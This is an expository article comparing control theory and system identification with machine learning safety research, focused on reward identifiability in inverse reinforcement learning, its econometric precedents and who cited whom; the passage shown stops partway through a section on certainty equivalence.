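# How often machine learning safety research rediscovers results from control theory and system identification

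## Control theory, machine learning safety and what counts as a rediscovery

Control theory is the branch of engineering and mathematics that deals with steering systems that change over time, such as aircraft, chemical reactors and power grids. A controller repeatedly measures the system and applies an input. System identification is the related field of building models of such systems from records of their inputs and outputs. Control engineers have worked on both since the 1950s and 1960s, often with systems they only partly understood.

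Machine learning safety is a much younger field than control theory. Its researchers try to make learning systems, from walking robots to language models, behave acceptably even in situations that nobody specified in advance. As in control theory, the problems often involve a partly unknown system, actions that change what happens next, and data produced by those actions. It would therefore be surprising if the field never rediscovered a result from control theory. How often this happens depends a lot on what counts as "the same result", and deciding that requires some vocabulary from control theory.

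### One equation

Most of the basic vocabulary fits on a system with a single number in it:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t) + w(t)

Let x be the temperature of a reactor, in degrees above its target, and u the heating or cooling that an operator applies. We call x the *state* because, once its present value is known, the earlier history doesn't help predict the future. The constant a sets how much of the deviation carries over to the next step, b sets how strongly the input acts, and w is random noise. Control engineers call the system being controlled the *plant*.

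Suppose a = 1.2 and b = 1. With no input, a deviation of one degree grows to more than six degrees in ten steps. A schedule of inputs fixed in advance cannot respond to the noise, but *feedback* can. Under the rule u = −k·x, the equation becomes x(t+1) = (a − b·k)·x(t) + w(t). This is a *closed loop*, because the system's outputs influence its later inputs. With k = 0.7 the multiplier is 0.5, so deviations halve at every step. The loop is *stable* when the multiplier is strictly between −1 and 1, which here means any k between 0.2 and 2.2.

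A *Lyapunov function* is an energy-like quantity, zero at the target and positive elsewhere, that never rises as the system runs. Finding one proves stability without solving for the trajectory. For the reactor, one such function is V(x) = x², which, ignoring noise, changes by ((a − b·k)² − 1)·x² per step, or −0.75·x² when k = 0.7. With noise, the requirement holds only on average or with high probability. A single linear equation doesn't need this method. It is useful for nonlinear systems, where the trajectories have no formula but one can still check an inequality. There is no general method for finding Lyapunov functions. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) describes thousands of papers on adaptive control over three decades in which constructing the Lyapunov function was a large part of the work.

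Many gains stabilise the reactor, so which one should the operator use? The *linear quadratic regulator*, or LQR, chooses the gain that minimises the running total of q·x² + r·u², where q and r set the price of deviation and the price of effort. The answer comes from the Riccati equation, which for one variable reads

p = q + a²p − a²b²p² / (r + b²p), with k = a·b·p / (r + b²p).

Setting q = r = 1 gives p ≈ 1.95 and k ≈ 0.79. Without noise, p·x² is the total future cost from state x. Vernade and colleagues point out that it falls at each step by exactly that step's cost, which makes it a Lyapunov function, so the optimal controller here is also stable. Engineers learned not to rely too heavily on this link between optimality and stability. In 1978 John Doyle showed that an optimal controller has no guaranteed safety margins when it must also estimate the state from noisy measurements.

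### When a and b are unknown

So far we have assumed that the engineer knows a and b. Usually the engineer has to estimate them from a log of past states and inputs, which is called system identification. The simplest method is least squares, which picks the estimates â and b̂ that best predict each x(t+1) from x(t) and u(t).

Now suppose the whole log comes from a reactor running under u = −0.7·x. The next state is then always 0.5·x(t) plus noise. The true pair (1.2, 1) fits this log, but so do (1.9, 2) and (0.5, 0), even though the input has no effect on a reactor with the last pair. This is a failure of *identifiability*, meaning that even perfect, unlimited data of this kind would not determine the unknown quantity.

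What helps is varying the input, and *persistent excitation* states how much variation is enough. Put the two explanatory quantities into a vector φ(t) = (x(t), u(t)). In the discrete-time form that Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, give, a bounded φ is persistently exciting if there are a window length T and a number α > 0 such that, for every starting time t,

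φ(t)φ(t)ᵀ + φ(t+1)φ(t+1)ᵀ + … + φ(t+T)φ(t+T)ᵀ ≥ α·I.

Here I is the identity matrix, and the inequality means that every direction in the space of φ receives at least α of signal within every window. A single observation covers only one direction, so coverage has to build up over time. In the reactor log, φ always points along (1, −0.7), so the direction (0.7, 1) receives no signal and the condition fails. Adding small random changes to the input would fix this.

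The jolts also disturb the reactor, which the operator was trying to avoid. The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum named this tension *dual control* in 1960, because an input has to probe the system and control it at the same time. Machine learning researchers call much the same tension the exploration-exploitation trade-off.

*Adaptive control* combines estimation and control in one loop and adjusts the controller during operation. The obvious method, *certainty equivalence*, repeatedly computes the controller that would be best if the current estimates were exactly right, applies it, and updates the estimates. The estimates can stop improving while they are still wrong. Suppose they have settled at b̂ = 2 and â ≈ 2.16. The LQR gain for a reactor with those values is about 0.96. The predicted multiplier is then 2.16 − 2 × 0.96 ≈ 0.24, and the real reactor's multiplier is 1.2 − 0.96 ≈ 0.24.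 Because prediction and observation agree, the estimates are not corrected, and the reactor runs indefinitely at an average cost about 5 per cent above the best achievable one. Annaswamy and Fradkov cite a more general 1985 result by Becker and colleagues that, in a standard class of noisy linear systems, the estimates can converge to false values with positive probability.

Wrong parameter estimates may not matter if the goal is control. Many adaptive controllers provably hold a system to its target without ever learning its true parameters. Annaswamy and Fradkov think control should take priority in real-time decisions, since the system has to behave well before learning is complete. Engineers had more trouble with stability. The "MIT rule" of 1958, an early adaptation scheme, was in effect gradient descent on the squared tracking error. It could go unstable, and engineers replaced it with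 update rules derived from Lyapunov functions. During the same period, an X-15 research aircraft with an adaptive controller aboard crashed, killing its pilot.

### Two vocabularies

*Reinforcement learning* is the part of machine learning closest to control theory. A program learns a policy, or rule for choosing actions, from the rewards its actions bring. Vernade and colleagues match up the two fields' notation, and Brunke, Greeff and colleagues wrote the review *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) partly to give the two communities a common vocabulary. The main correspondences are as follows.

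| Control theory | Machine learning | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | Environment | Same |
| Controller | Policy | Same |
| Input, u | Action, a | Same |
| Cost, to minimise | Reward, to maximise | Same up to sign |
| Cost-to-go | Value function | Same up to sign |
| Dynamics plus a disturbance | Transition probabilities | Two descriptions of one thing |
| System identification | Learning a dynamics model | Close, though reinforcement learning often models only what the task needs |
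| Indirect control | Model-based reinforcement learning | Close |
| Direct control | Model-free reinforcement learning | Close |
| Matching condition | Realisability: the model class contains a right answer | Similar role in proofs |
| Persistent excitation | Exploration conditions | Related, but not equivalent |

The fields also use some of the same symbols and words for different things. V usually stands for a Lyapunov function in control and a value function in reinforcement learning. The two coincide (up to sign) for the LQR, but not in general. Control engineers call a process "continuous" when it runs without resets, whereas reinforcement learning researchers call that "continuing" and use "continuous" for states or actions that are real numbers. The meanings of "stability" differ even more. In control, it concerns trajectories that stay near a target, but learning theorists also use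 it to describe an algorithm whose output barely changes when one training example changes.

### Common roots

Both fields descend from *dynamic programming*, the method that Richard Bellman set out in the 1950s. Its central idea is that the best achievable cost from a state equals the cost of the best next action plus the best achievable cost from wherever that action leads:

J(x) = min over u of { cost(x, u) + average of J(next state) }

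Applying this to the linear system with quadratic cost gives the Riccati equation, and applying it to a finite table of states and actions gives the standard algorithms of introductory reinforcement learning.

According to *From self-tuning regulators to reinforcement learning and back again* (Matni, Proutiere and colleagues, 2019), Bellman also proposed a way to control unknown systems, in principle, by enlarging the state to include the controller's current probability distribution over the unknown parameters. For the reactor, the state would then be the temperature together with a distribution over a and b. Dynamic programming on that larger state automatically balances probing the system against steering it. But the computation grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so it is feasible only for tiny problems. The approximations that people devised to get around this eventually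 became part of modern reinforcement learning.

Most control engineers used self-tuning regulators, a more practical approach that estimates a model and acts on it as data arrive. Reinforcement learning also drew on work from the 1980s by researchers interested in brains and neural networks. They developed temporal-difference learning, which corrects a prediction of future reward using the next prediction. In 1992 Richard Sutton, Andrew Barto and Ronald Williams explicitly acknowledged the connection to control in the title of their paper, "Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control".

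Matni and colleagues, writing for control theorists, observe that a self-tuning regulator and a modern reinforcement learning algorithm appear at first to have the same objective, yet the two communities had relatively little contact until recently. Vernade and colleagues describe decades of mutual influence but also find a significant gap, which has begun to narrow as control adopts learned components and reinforcement learning is applied to physical machines. These accounts are compatible if the influence came through a few people and a few textbooks, which seems plausible but is hard to establish from histories alone.

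### Which machine learning counts as safety research

*Safe reinforcement learning* is the obvious candidate. It means learning a policy while respecting constraints, ideally during training as well as after it. Brunke and colleagues distinguish three strengths of guarantee. If the constraint is that the reactor never strays more than five degrees from target, the strongest guarantee is that this holds at every step, and a weaker one is that it holds with some stated probability. The weakest only encourages the controller to meet the constraint, for example by penalizing violations or capping the expected total violation. If the noise is Gaussian, no controller can provide the strongest guarantee, because a large enough shock is always possible. Robust control gets its firm guarantees by assuming a known bound on the disturbances, so a reader comparing safety claims across the two fields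 should look for that assumption first.

A narrow definition would leave out four relevant areas of work. *Reward learning* infers what a person or program is trying to achieve, so that a machine can pursue the right goal. Work on *robustness to feedback* deals with models whose outputs alter the data they later see, as when a system's recommendations change what its users click. *Interpretability* researchers try to work out what a trained network computes internally. Theoretical work on *agents* studies, for instance, what any sufficiently capable agent must know about its surroundings. All four areas include a question that a system identification specialist would recognise, namely what the observed inputs and outputs determine about the system that produced them.

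Control theory and machine learning safety overlap in practice. Brunke and colleagues, who work at an aerospace institute, report that the safe reinforcement learning literature grew from tens of publications to more than a thousand within a few years. A paper at a machine learning conference may have a control theorist among its authors. If that paper omits an old reference, the omission is more surprising than it would be from an author trained only in computer science.

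### Telling a rediscovery from a resemblance

To determine how two results are related, one has to write both in the same notation and compare their assumptions. The later result may be identical to the earlier one, a special case of it, or a generalisation that covers additional systems. The two may also be merely analogous, sharing an intuition although neither follows from the other.

The exploration condition in the table resembles persistent excitation but is not equivalent to it. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, converges to the right values for a finite problem only if the learner visits every pair of state and action infinitely often. Persistent excitation is a stronger condition in this setting. To see this, let φ(t) be a vector with one entry per pair, equal to 1 for the pair visited at time t and 0 elsewhere. The sum in the definition of persistent excitation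 is then a diagonal matrix of visit counts, so the condition requires at least one visit to every pair in every window of length T. This implies infinitely many visits, but the converse fails because visits can go on forever while the gaps between them keep growing. The two convergence theorems also reach different conclusions, one about estimates of a system's parameters and the other about the values of actions, so they are analogous but not identical.

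A *rediscovery*, in the strict sense, is a result that someone obtains again without citing an earlier result that is the same or implies it. An uncited generalisation is therefore a rediscovery only of the part that the older theorem already covered. If a paper cites its source, the result is an *acknowledged import*, however close the resemblance. A citation added years later credits the earlier work, but researchers may still have duplicated it. Two papers that share only a word, such as "stability" used in two different senses, are not a case of rediscovery.

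Rediscovery wastes effort, but for safety, missing the conditions under which a result fails is probably a more serious problem. A mature field lists these conditions alongside its theorems, often after something broke, and someone who derives a theorem again does not get the list. The second version is frequently better in some respect, though. Matni and colleagues describe a recurring case. Before the 2000s, with few exceptions, work on system identification and adaptive control showed what happens in the limit, such as that â eventually approaches a in the reactor example. Newer results draw on high-dimensional statistics to bound the error after a given number of measurements, which is what an engineer needs to decide when to stop testing.

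### Multiple discovery and vanished citations

The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the study of repeated discovery its standard vocabulary. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, uses the word *multiples* for discoveries that scientists make independently of one another, whether at nearly the same time or many years apart. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed about 150 of them by 1922. Merton noted that the idea of multiples had itself been rediscovered several times.

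Optimism in the face of uncertainty is an example of independent discovery from the history of learning and control. A learner following this principle acts as if the most favourable hypothesis still consistent with the data were true, so that it gathers information where the potential gain is largest. Vernade and colleagues credit the principle to two independent sources, a 1982 control paper by Kumar and Becker and a 1985 statistics paper by Lai and Robbins.

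Besides collecting examples, Merton hypothesised in 1961 that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in the blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science*), so that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. The hypothesis is hard to refute, because one can always suppose that a second discoverer would have come along had the first not published, but it is still useful. If Merton was even partly right, a handful of rediscoveries between two neighbouring fields is unremarkable, and the interesting question is whether there are more than one would expect.

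Merton also saw some value in repetition. A published finding can go unnoticed in the literature, so that it "must be issued anew". Several independent versions are more likely to be noticed, and they help to confirm that the finding is true, although Merton conceded that people have independently arrived at errors too. The argument works best within a single science, where researchers eventually come across the different versions. When two fields seldom read each other's work, a second discovery can establish a result in the new field while researchers there remain unaware of the earlier version and its caveats.

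The other concept, *obliteration by incorporation*, is a warning about evidence. In *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), Merton uses the term for findings that become so much part of accepted knowledge that people use them without citing the source. For example, people can write "Lyapunov function" without looking up Aleksandr Lyapunov's 1892 dissertation. In *Hidden citations obscure true impact in science*, Meng, Varol and Barabási (2024) applied machine learning to the full text of papers to find "hidden citations", where the text clearly credits a discovery but doesn't cite the publication behind it. For influential discoveries, these outnumbered ordinary citations.

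A missing reference alone is weak evidence of rediscovery. A paper that uses a Kalman filter by name without citing a source has not rediscovered it, but one that derives the same recursion under a new name and mentions no predecessor may have. Even then, readers cannot tell from the text whether the authors were unaware of the older work or just left it out, which is a good reason to define rediscovery by what authors cited rather than what they knew.

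Merton thought that many such omissions do little harm, because "knowing peers" recognize the uncredited source. This holds within a field, but machine learning researchers reading control theory often lack that knowledge, so they have more trouble finding a result that control engineers no longer attribute to anyone.

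## Inferring goals from behaviour

To design a controller for the reactor, an engineer chooses weights q and r for deviation and effort, then solves the Riccati equation to find the best gain. In the inverse problem, someone who has learned the operator's gain by watching looks for the weights that would make that gain the best one. Control engineers call this *inverse optimal control*. Economists met the same problem when they tried to infer people's preferences from their choices over time, and they call their models *dynamic discrete choice*. Machine learning researchers call it *inverse reinforcement learning*, and they are interested in it because demonstrating a task is often easier than writing down a reward for it.

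### Kalman's question

Rudolf Kalman posed the problem in 1964, in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* For the reactor, the solution takes a few lines. Solving the Riccati equation for every pair of positive weights q and r gives gains between about 0.37 and 1.2, and the gain depends only on the ratio q/r. For example, a gain of 0.7 is optimal when q/r = 0.56. An operator who uses a gain of 1.5 also keeps the reactor stable, but no positive weights make that gain optimal.

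Kalman's theorem covers continuous-time systems with one input and any number of state variables. Feed a sine wave of frequency ω into the loop, follow it once around, and write −L(iω) for the complex number that multiplies it on the way. Leaving aside some technical conditions, a stabilising controller is optimal for some quadratic cost exactly when

|1 + L(iω)| ≥ 1 at every frequency ω.

The simplest case is dx/dt = a·x + b·u, with a > 0 and u = −k·x. Here L(iω) = b·k/(iω − a), so

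|1 + L(iω)|² = (ω² + (b·k − a)²) / (ω² + a²).

Consider an unstable system ẋ = ax + bu, with a > 0 and feedback u = −kx. Its return difference, |1 + bk/(iω − a)|, is at least 1 at every frequency ω when b·k ≥ 2a, whereas stability only needs b·k > a. A controller that is optimal for a quadratic cost must meet the first condition, so it uses at least twice the minimum stabilising gain. This factor of two is one of the safety margins that Doyle showed can vanish once the controller also has to estimate the state.

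Passing Kalman's test is informative because some controllers fail it, but they fail only because Kalman restricted the cost to a quadratic in the state plus a multiple of u². If we also allow products of x and u, the cost (u + k·x)² makes every stabilising gain optimal, so the claim that the operator is optimising something would be true of any stabilising controller. Even with the restriction, the cost is usually not unique. With two state variables, for example, the controller's two gains are too few to determine the cost's three weights on the state.

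### Bus engines

Economists had their own reason to infer preferences from behaviour. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a statistical model of how people behave under existing rules is a poor guide to what they will do under new ones, because people adapt. Predicting what they will do then requires knowing their preferences. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark's tax on new cars, which had been so high for so long that past data could not show the effect of cutting it. Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated car owners' preferences and calculated that a lower tax on new cars, combined with a higher tax on fuel, would leave most Danes better off while raising revenue and cutting emissions.

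John Rust, the second author of that survey, built the standard model in 1987 to explain when the maintenance manager of a bus fleet replaced engines. At any mileage, the manager can keep the old engine and risk a breakdown, or pay for a replacement. An optimiser with a fixed reward would always replace at the same mileage, but real managers don't. Rust therefore added a random shock to the reward of each action, which the manager sees and the economist does not. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution (bell-shaped, with a longer right tail), the optimal behaviour satisfies three equations:

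Q(s,a) = f(s,a) + γ·E[V(s′)]

V(s) = λ·log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ), summing over actions a

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ)

Here f(s,a) is the reward for action a in state s, s′ is the next state, and the *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. V(s) is the expected total reward from s onwards, including shocks. Q(s,a) is the same total if the first action is a, excluding that action's own shock. The policy π(a|s) is the probability of choosing a in state s, and λ sets the size of the shocks. Economists call the last line the *logit* formula, and machine learning researchers call it *softmax*. Better actions get higher probability, and the best action's probability approaches 1 as λ shrinks towards zero.

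To estimate f, Rust's method guesses its parameters, solves these equations, compares the predicted choices with the log and adjusts the guess. Solving the equations again for every guess is slow. In 1993 Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a shortcut. Taking logarithms of the last line gives

λ·log(π(a|s)/π(a′|s)) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′),

so the frequencies of choices directly reveal differences in Q. They reveal nothing about the level of Q in each state, however. Magnac and Thesmar worked out in 2002 what this leaves undetermined.

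### Learning from demonstrations

Stuart Russell brought the problem of inferring rewards from behaviour to machine learning in 1998, and Andrew Ng and Russell published algorithms for it in 2000. They assumed that the demonstrator always acts optimally. Many rewards fit this assumption; a constant reward, for example, makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell chose the reward under which the demonstrator's policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin.

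Margin methods cope badly with real demonstrations, which are noisy and sometimes poor. In 2010, Brian Ziebart and colleagues replaced the margin with *maximum causal entropy*. Their method describes behaviour by features, such as the distance a driver covers on motorways. Among all policies whose average features match the demonstrator's, it picks the most random one. This avoids assumptions that the data don't require. "Causal" means that only the randomness in the agent's own choices counts. A 2008 version also counted the randomness of the environment, which biased it towards risky behaviour. That earlier version correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of the routes in unseen data from taxi drivers in Pittsburgh.

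The policy that solves Ziebart's problem satisfies Rust's three equations, even though Rust modelled bus maintenance with hidden shocks and Ziebart's rule chooses the most random policy.

### One model with two explanations

Rust's agent sees the shocks and picks the action with the largest sum of Q and shock. For independent Gumbel shocks with mean zero and scale λ, the expected value of the largest sum is exactly λ·log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ), and the agent picks action a with the softmax probability.

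The other agent has no shocks. It chooses probabilities π(a) to maximise

Σ π(a)·Q(s,a) + λ·H(π), where H(π) = −Σ π(a)·log π(a).

H is the *entropy* of the policy, a measure of its randomness, so this agent gets a bonus for being unpredictable. At the maximum, Q(s,a) − λ·log π(a) must be the same for every action, because otherwise the agent could gain by shifting probability from one action to another. So π(a) is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/λ), which is softmax again, and substituting it back gives a maximum of λ·log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ).

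Both agents therefore have the same V, and so the same Q and policy. Kang (2026) proves the equivalence in full in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, including that the equations have only one solution. The entropy bonus equals the average shock of the chosen action. For example, when two actions are equally good, taking the one with the larger shock adds 0.69·λ on average, and the entropy of a fair coin toss is log 2, or 0.69.

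No one can distinguish the two explanations from a record of states and actions, but the randomness means something different in each. In Rust's model, the manager's choices vary because of real advantages that the economist can't see, whereas in the entropy model the agent likes to randomise. Rawat and Rust find this odd as a theory of people, because it is unclear why anyone would care about the entropy of their own policy. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) used a third interpretation, in which the variation is error. Their model applies softmax to the Q-values of an agent that expects to act optimally from the next step on, so its equations differ slightly from those of the other two.

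### What a policy leaves undetermined

Take the logarithm of the softmax formula, insert the definition of Q and solve for the reward:

f(s,a) = λ·log π(a|s) − γ·E[V(s′)] + V(s).

With enough data, an observer knows π and the probabilities of each next state. If the observer also knows γ and λ, they need only V to calculate the reward f. The central theorem of *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) is that V could be any function of the state. Whichever function v is put in place of V, the formula gives a reward f that would make an agent behave exactly as observed.

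To check this, insert v into the equation for V. The formula gives f(s,a) + γ·E[v(s′)] = λ·log π(a|s) + v(s), so the right-hand side becomes

λ·log Σ exp((λ·log π(a|s) + v(s))/λ) = v(s) + λ·log Σ π(a|s) = v(s),

because the probabilities sum to 1. Thus v solves the equation, and as γ is below 1 there is no other solution. The resulting policy is exp(λ·log π(a|s)/λ), which is π.

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward has n·k unknown numbers. The policy supplies only n·(k − 1), because the probabilities in each state sum to one. The n missing numbers are the values of v. More data from the same setting cannot supply them, just as a longer log from the reactor under u = −0.7·x could not separate a from b. The theorem also means that every policy that gives each action a positive probability is optimal for infinitely many rewards, whereas a control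 law can fail Kalman's test.

Two rewards from this family differ by a term of the form v(s) − γ·E[v(s′)]. Reinforcement learning researchers already knew this expression from *reward shaping*, which means adding extra rewards to speed up learning. Carelessly chosen extras can lead a program to go round in circles collecting them. In 1999 Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved that extras of the form γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s), for any function Φ of the state, leave the optimal policy unchanged in every environment. Setting Φ = −v gives the term above. Because these extras don't change the optimal policy, a designer can add them safely, but an observer can't recover the original reward from that policy.

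### A two-state example

Suppose there are two states, A and B. Action 1 always leads to A and action 2 always leads to B. The true reward is zero everywhere, γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. The agent has no reason to prefer either action, so it chooses each half the time.

Now take v(A) = 0 and v(B) = 10. The formula gives four rewards, each including the constant log 0.5. Adding a constant to every reward changes no behaviour, so we can drop it:

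| | Action 1 (to A) | Action 2 (to B) |
|---|---|---|
| In state A | 0 | −9 |
| In state B | 10 | 1 |

An agent with these strong preferences also chooses 50/50. In state A, action 2 gives 9 less reward now than action 1 but leads to B, where the agent is 10 better off. Discounted by one step, that gain is worth 9, so the two actions tie. They also tie in state B, where action 1 gives 9 more reward now but forfeits the gain of 10.

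The dynamics then change so that no action affects the state. Both actions now lead to the same future, so only the immediate reward matters. In either state, the inferred reward for action 1 is 9 higher than for action 2. It predicts that the agent will choose action 2 about once in 8,100 decisions, but the real agent still chooses it half the time. If we had picked v(B) = −10, the inferred reward would have fitted the original behaviour just as well but predicted action 2 almost always.

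Real systems can fail in the same way. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which Fu and colleagues disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot that had learned to walk from demonstrations. A method that ties the reward to the dynamics of the training environment failed completely, while one that tries to separate them produced a reward with which the robot learned to crawl. But the second method's guarantee requires deterministic dynamics and a reward that does not depend on the action, and many economic choices meet neither condition.

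### Information that settles the reward

The econometricians' usual remedy is an *anchor action*, one action in each state whose reward the researcher already knows. In Rust's model it is replacing the engine, because the price of an engine is not a matter of inference. If the anchor a₀ has reward zero, the formula for f becomes

V(s) = γ·E[V(s′), given a₀] − λ·log π(a₀|s).

Everything here except V is observable, and the equation has one solution. In the example, using action 1 as the anchor gives V = 6.93 in both states and zero for all four rewards, which is correct.

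Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, since for any policy there is a reward that satisfies the anchor and fits the policy. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". The example supports Rawat and Rust when someone wants to predict behaviour under new dynamics. If the true rewards were 0, −9, 10 and 1, an analyst who wrongly set the reward of action 1 to zero in both states would again recover zeros everywhere. Those zeros would fit perfectly but give the wrong prediction for the frozen world. An anchor is most credible where an action really ends the process, as when a reader abandons a serial and gets nothing further from it.

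Cao and colleagues look for more varied observations instead. Suppose a second agent has the same reward but a discount factor of 0.5. If the reward is zero, this agent also chooses each action half the time. If the rewards are 0, −9, 10 and 1, state B is still worth 10 more than A, but one step of discounting cuts that to 5, which no longer makes up for the reward of −9. The agent would choose action 1 about 98 per cent of the time, so watching it rules out the false reward.

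A change in the dynamics works in the same way. Their general theorem says that two agents with one reward determine it up to a constant if the two settings are "value-distinguishing". Marking the second agent's quantities with a tilde, this means that

w(s) − γ·E[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃·Ẽ[w̃(s′)]

can hold for every state and action only if w or w̃ is constant. In a simulation with ten states and five actions, the authors fitted a reward to one policy from six random starting points. Every fit reproduced the behaviour, but the rewards were wrong. Adding a second policy with a different discount factor let them recover the true reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

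Two settings that barely differ satisfy the condition in theory, but they magnify any error in the estimated policies. A second agent is also hard to find, because nobody can reset a person's patience, and two people with different patience may well want different things. Changing a person's circumstances is more practical, provided that their goals stay the same.

### What different kinds of data can reveal

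In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) extend the question from behaviour to other evidence about rewards, such as people's judgements of which of two recorded episodes is better. For each kind of data, they derive which changes to the reward would leave the data unchanged. They call a sequence of states and actions a *trajectory*, and any finite piece of one a *fragment*.

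| Unlimited data of this kind | Changes to the reward that it cannot detect |
|---|---|
| Which actions are optimal | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Softmax choice probabilities | Shaping, and redistribution among next states |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping that is equal at all starting states, and changes to unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Only changes to transitions that cannot happen |
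| Error-free comparisons of fragments | At least a change of scale, and in some environments more |

Noisy comparisons are more informative than error-free ones, which is why the last two rows may look reversed. The model assumes that a person errs more often when the two options are close in value. The error rate therefore reveals how much better one option is, whereas error-free answers reveal only which is better. This result depends on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

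Skalse and colleagues let the reward depend on the state an action leads to, so reward can be redistributed among next states. If an action leads to two states with equal probability, raising the reward for reaching one by 5 and lowering the reward for reaching the other by 5 leaves the average unchanged. Once the probabilities change, the average changes too. They prove that, for any action whose consequences differ between training and deployment, a reward can be chosen that fits the training data perfectly and has any given average value in deployment. Dependence on the next state also weakens the two-environment remedy. Cao and colleagues assume that both agents share the same f(s,a), but if the reward depends on the next state, f(s,a) changes with the dynamics.

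Ambiguity about the reward is harmless when every reward that fits the data leads to the same decision. In a fixed environment, most of these data sources provide enough information to compute an optimal policy. Error-free comparisons are an exception because they don't show how much better one outcome is than another, which is needed to choose between gambles.

### Who cited whom

Cao and colleagues cited Kalman's 1964 paper, Lucas's critique and a 1978 study of labour demand by the economist Thomas Sargent, but not Rust, Hotz and Miller, or Magnac and Thesmar. Two years later, Skalse and colleagues cited a 1994 chapter by Rust and several later econometric papers, and noted that economists had studied identifiability extensively. They also cited a 2020 review of inverse optimal control, but not Kalman's paper or Magnac and Thesmar.

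The missing paper matters most for priority. Kang reports that Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that rewards which produce the same choice probabilities differ only by a function of the state, as derived above. By that account, the central theorem of Cao and colleagues, published nineteen years later, is a rediscovery in the strict sense, even though they looked for earlier work and traced it back to 1964. Their theorem on two agents goes further, and Rawat and Rust credit them with it. The result of Skalse and colleagues is a milder case, because they pointed readers to the econometric literature and the part that involves next states has no counterpart in the theorem Kang describes.

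By 2026, researchers were explicitly connecting inverse reinforcement learning with dynamic discrete choice models. Kang, who works at a business school, attributes the identification theorem both to Magnac and Thesmar and to Cao and colleagues. van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) treat the two literatures as one throughout *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. Rawat and Rust's survey also includes Kalman. Rust is not a neutral judge of whether his own field came first, but readers can check the algebra themselves.

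### What each field added

Kalman provided a test of whether behaviour is optimal for some cost function in a given class. The econometricians added anchor actions and a theory of statistical error for the estimates. They also insisted on predicting behaviour under changed conditions, where ambiguity about the goal can lead to wrong predictions. Their methods were practical mainly for small problems, because the usual fast algorithm for solving Rust's equations takes a number of operations that grows with the cube of the number of states.

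Machine learning made it possible to infer goals at a larger scale. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is a 2024 study by Barnes and colleagues, who inferred the route preferences of Google Maps users. They fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, which improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Methods of this kind rely on neural networks, and many learn directly from recorded transitions without a model of the environment. They still assume that people have correct beliefs about what their actions will lead to.

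Some recent work combines the strengths of both fields. Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) studied readers of serialised fiction with a machine learning method that uses the chapters' text as input. To identify the rewards, they followed an econometric approach and set the reward for quitting to zero. Van der Laan and colleagues show how to compute valid confidence intervals for quantities that depend on flexibly estimated rewards, which most inverse reinforcement learning methods don't provide.

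### Learning what people value

Suppose a machine is meant to learn what people value by watching them. Their behaviour in one environment is not enough to distinguish what they enjoy now from what they expect to gain later, even with unlimited data and a perfect model of how they choose.

Some questions don't require the separation. In an unchanged environment, the unknown terms v(s) − γ·v(s′) cancel when we add them up along a trajectory with discounting, leaving only v at the starting state, which is the same for every policy that starts there. van der Laan and colleagues use this to compare policies using log π in place of the reward. In the two-state example, always choosing action 2 from A gives a false reward of −9 at the first step and 1 at every later step. The discounted total is zero, the same as for action 1, so the false rewards rank these two policies correctly.

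A machine that acts on what it has learned about people's values faces a harder problem, because it will often change what people's actions lead to. The false reward failed in that situation. A designer can't show that the inferred values are right by showing that they reproduce the observed behaviour, since every reward in the family does so.

The model of how people choose is also wrong in practice. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most methods assume people discount exponentially and are indifferent to risk, while behavioural research suggests that often neither is true. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward. Learning the model and the reward together from the same behaviour doesn't solve this problem. Armstrong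 and Mindermann (2018) proved that degenerate solutions always remain.

Mistaken beliefs add another unknown. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers could assume they knew the reward, since a server wants to win the game. They could then infer what the servers believed about their chances, and they concluded that distorted beliefs explained the servers' poor choices. If the reward had also been unknown, the same serves might have looked like a preference for serving to one side.

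## Learning to control an unknown linear system

Adaptive control means pursuing a known goal in a system with unknown dynamics, whereas inferring someone's goal usually requires knowing how the surrounding system works. The reactor's operator knows the weights q and r but not the constants a and b, and must learn a and b while holding the temperature near its target. Machine learning researchers took up this problem in 2011, and much of the later work used it as a simple test case for reinforcement learning.

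### Acting as if the estimate were true

Certainty equivalence began as a theorem in economics that Herbert Simon published in 1956 and Henri Theil developed. It applies to problems with quadratic costs and linear dynamics. According to Hansen and Sargent's *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, the decision maker can first solve the problem as if the future were known, then replace the unknown values with the best forecasts. If the weather disturbs the reactor, for example, the operator loses nothing by planning with the forecast and ignoring its uncertainty.

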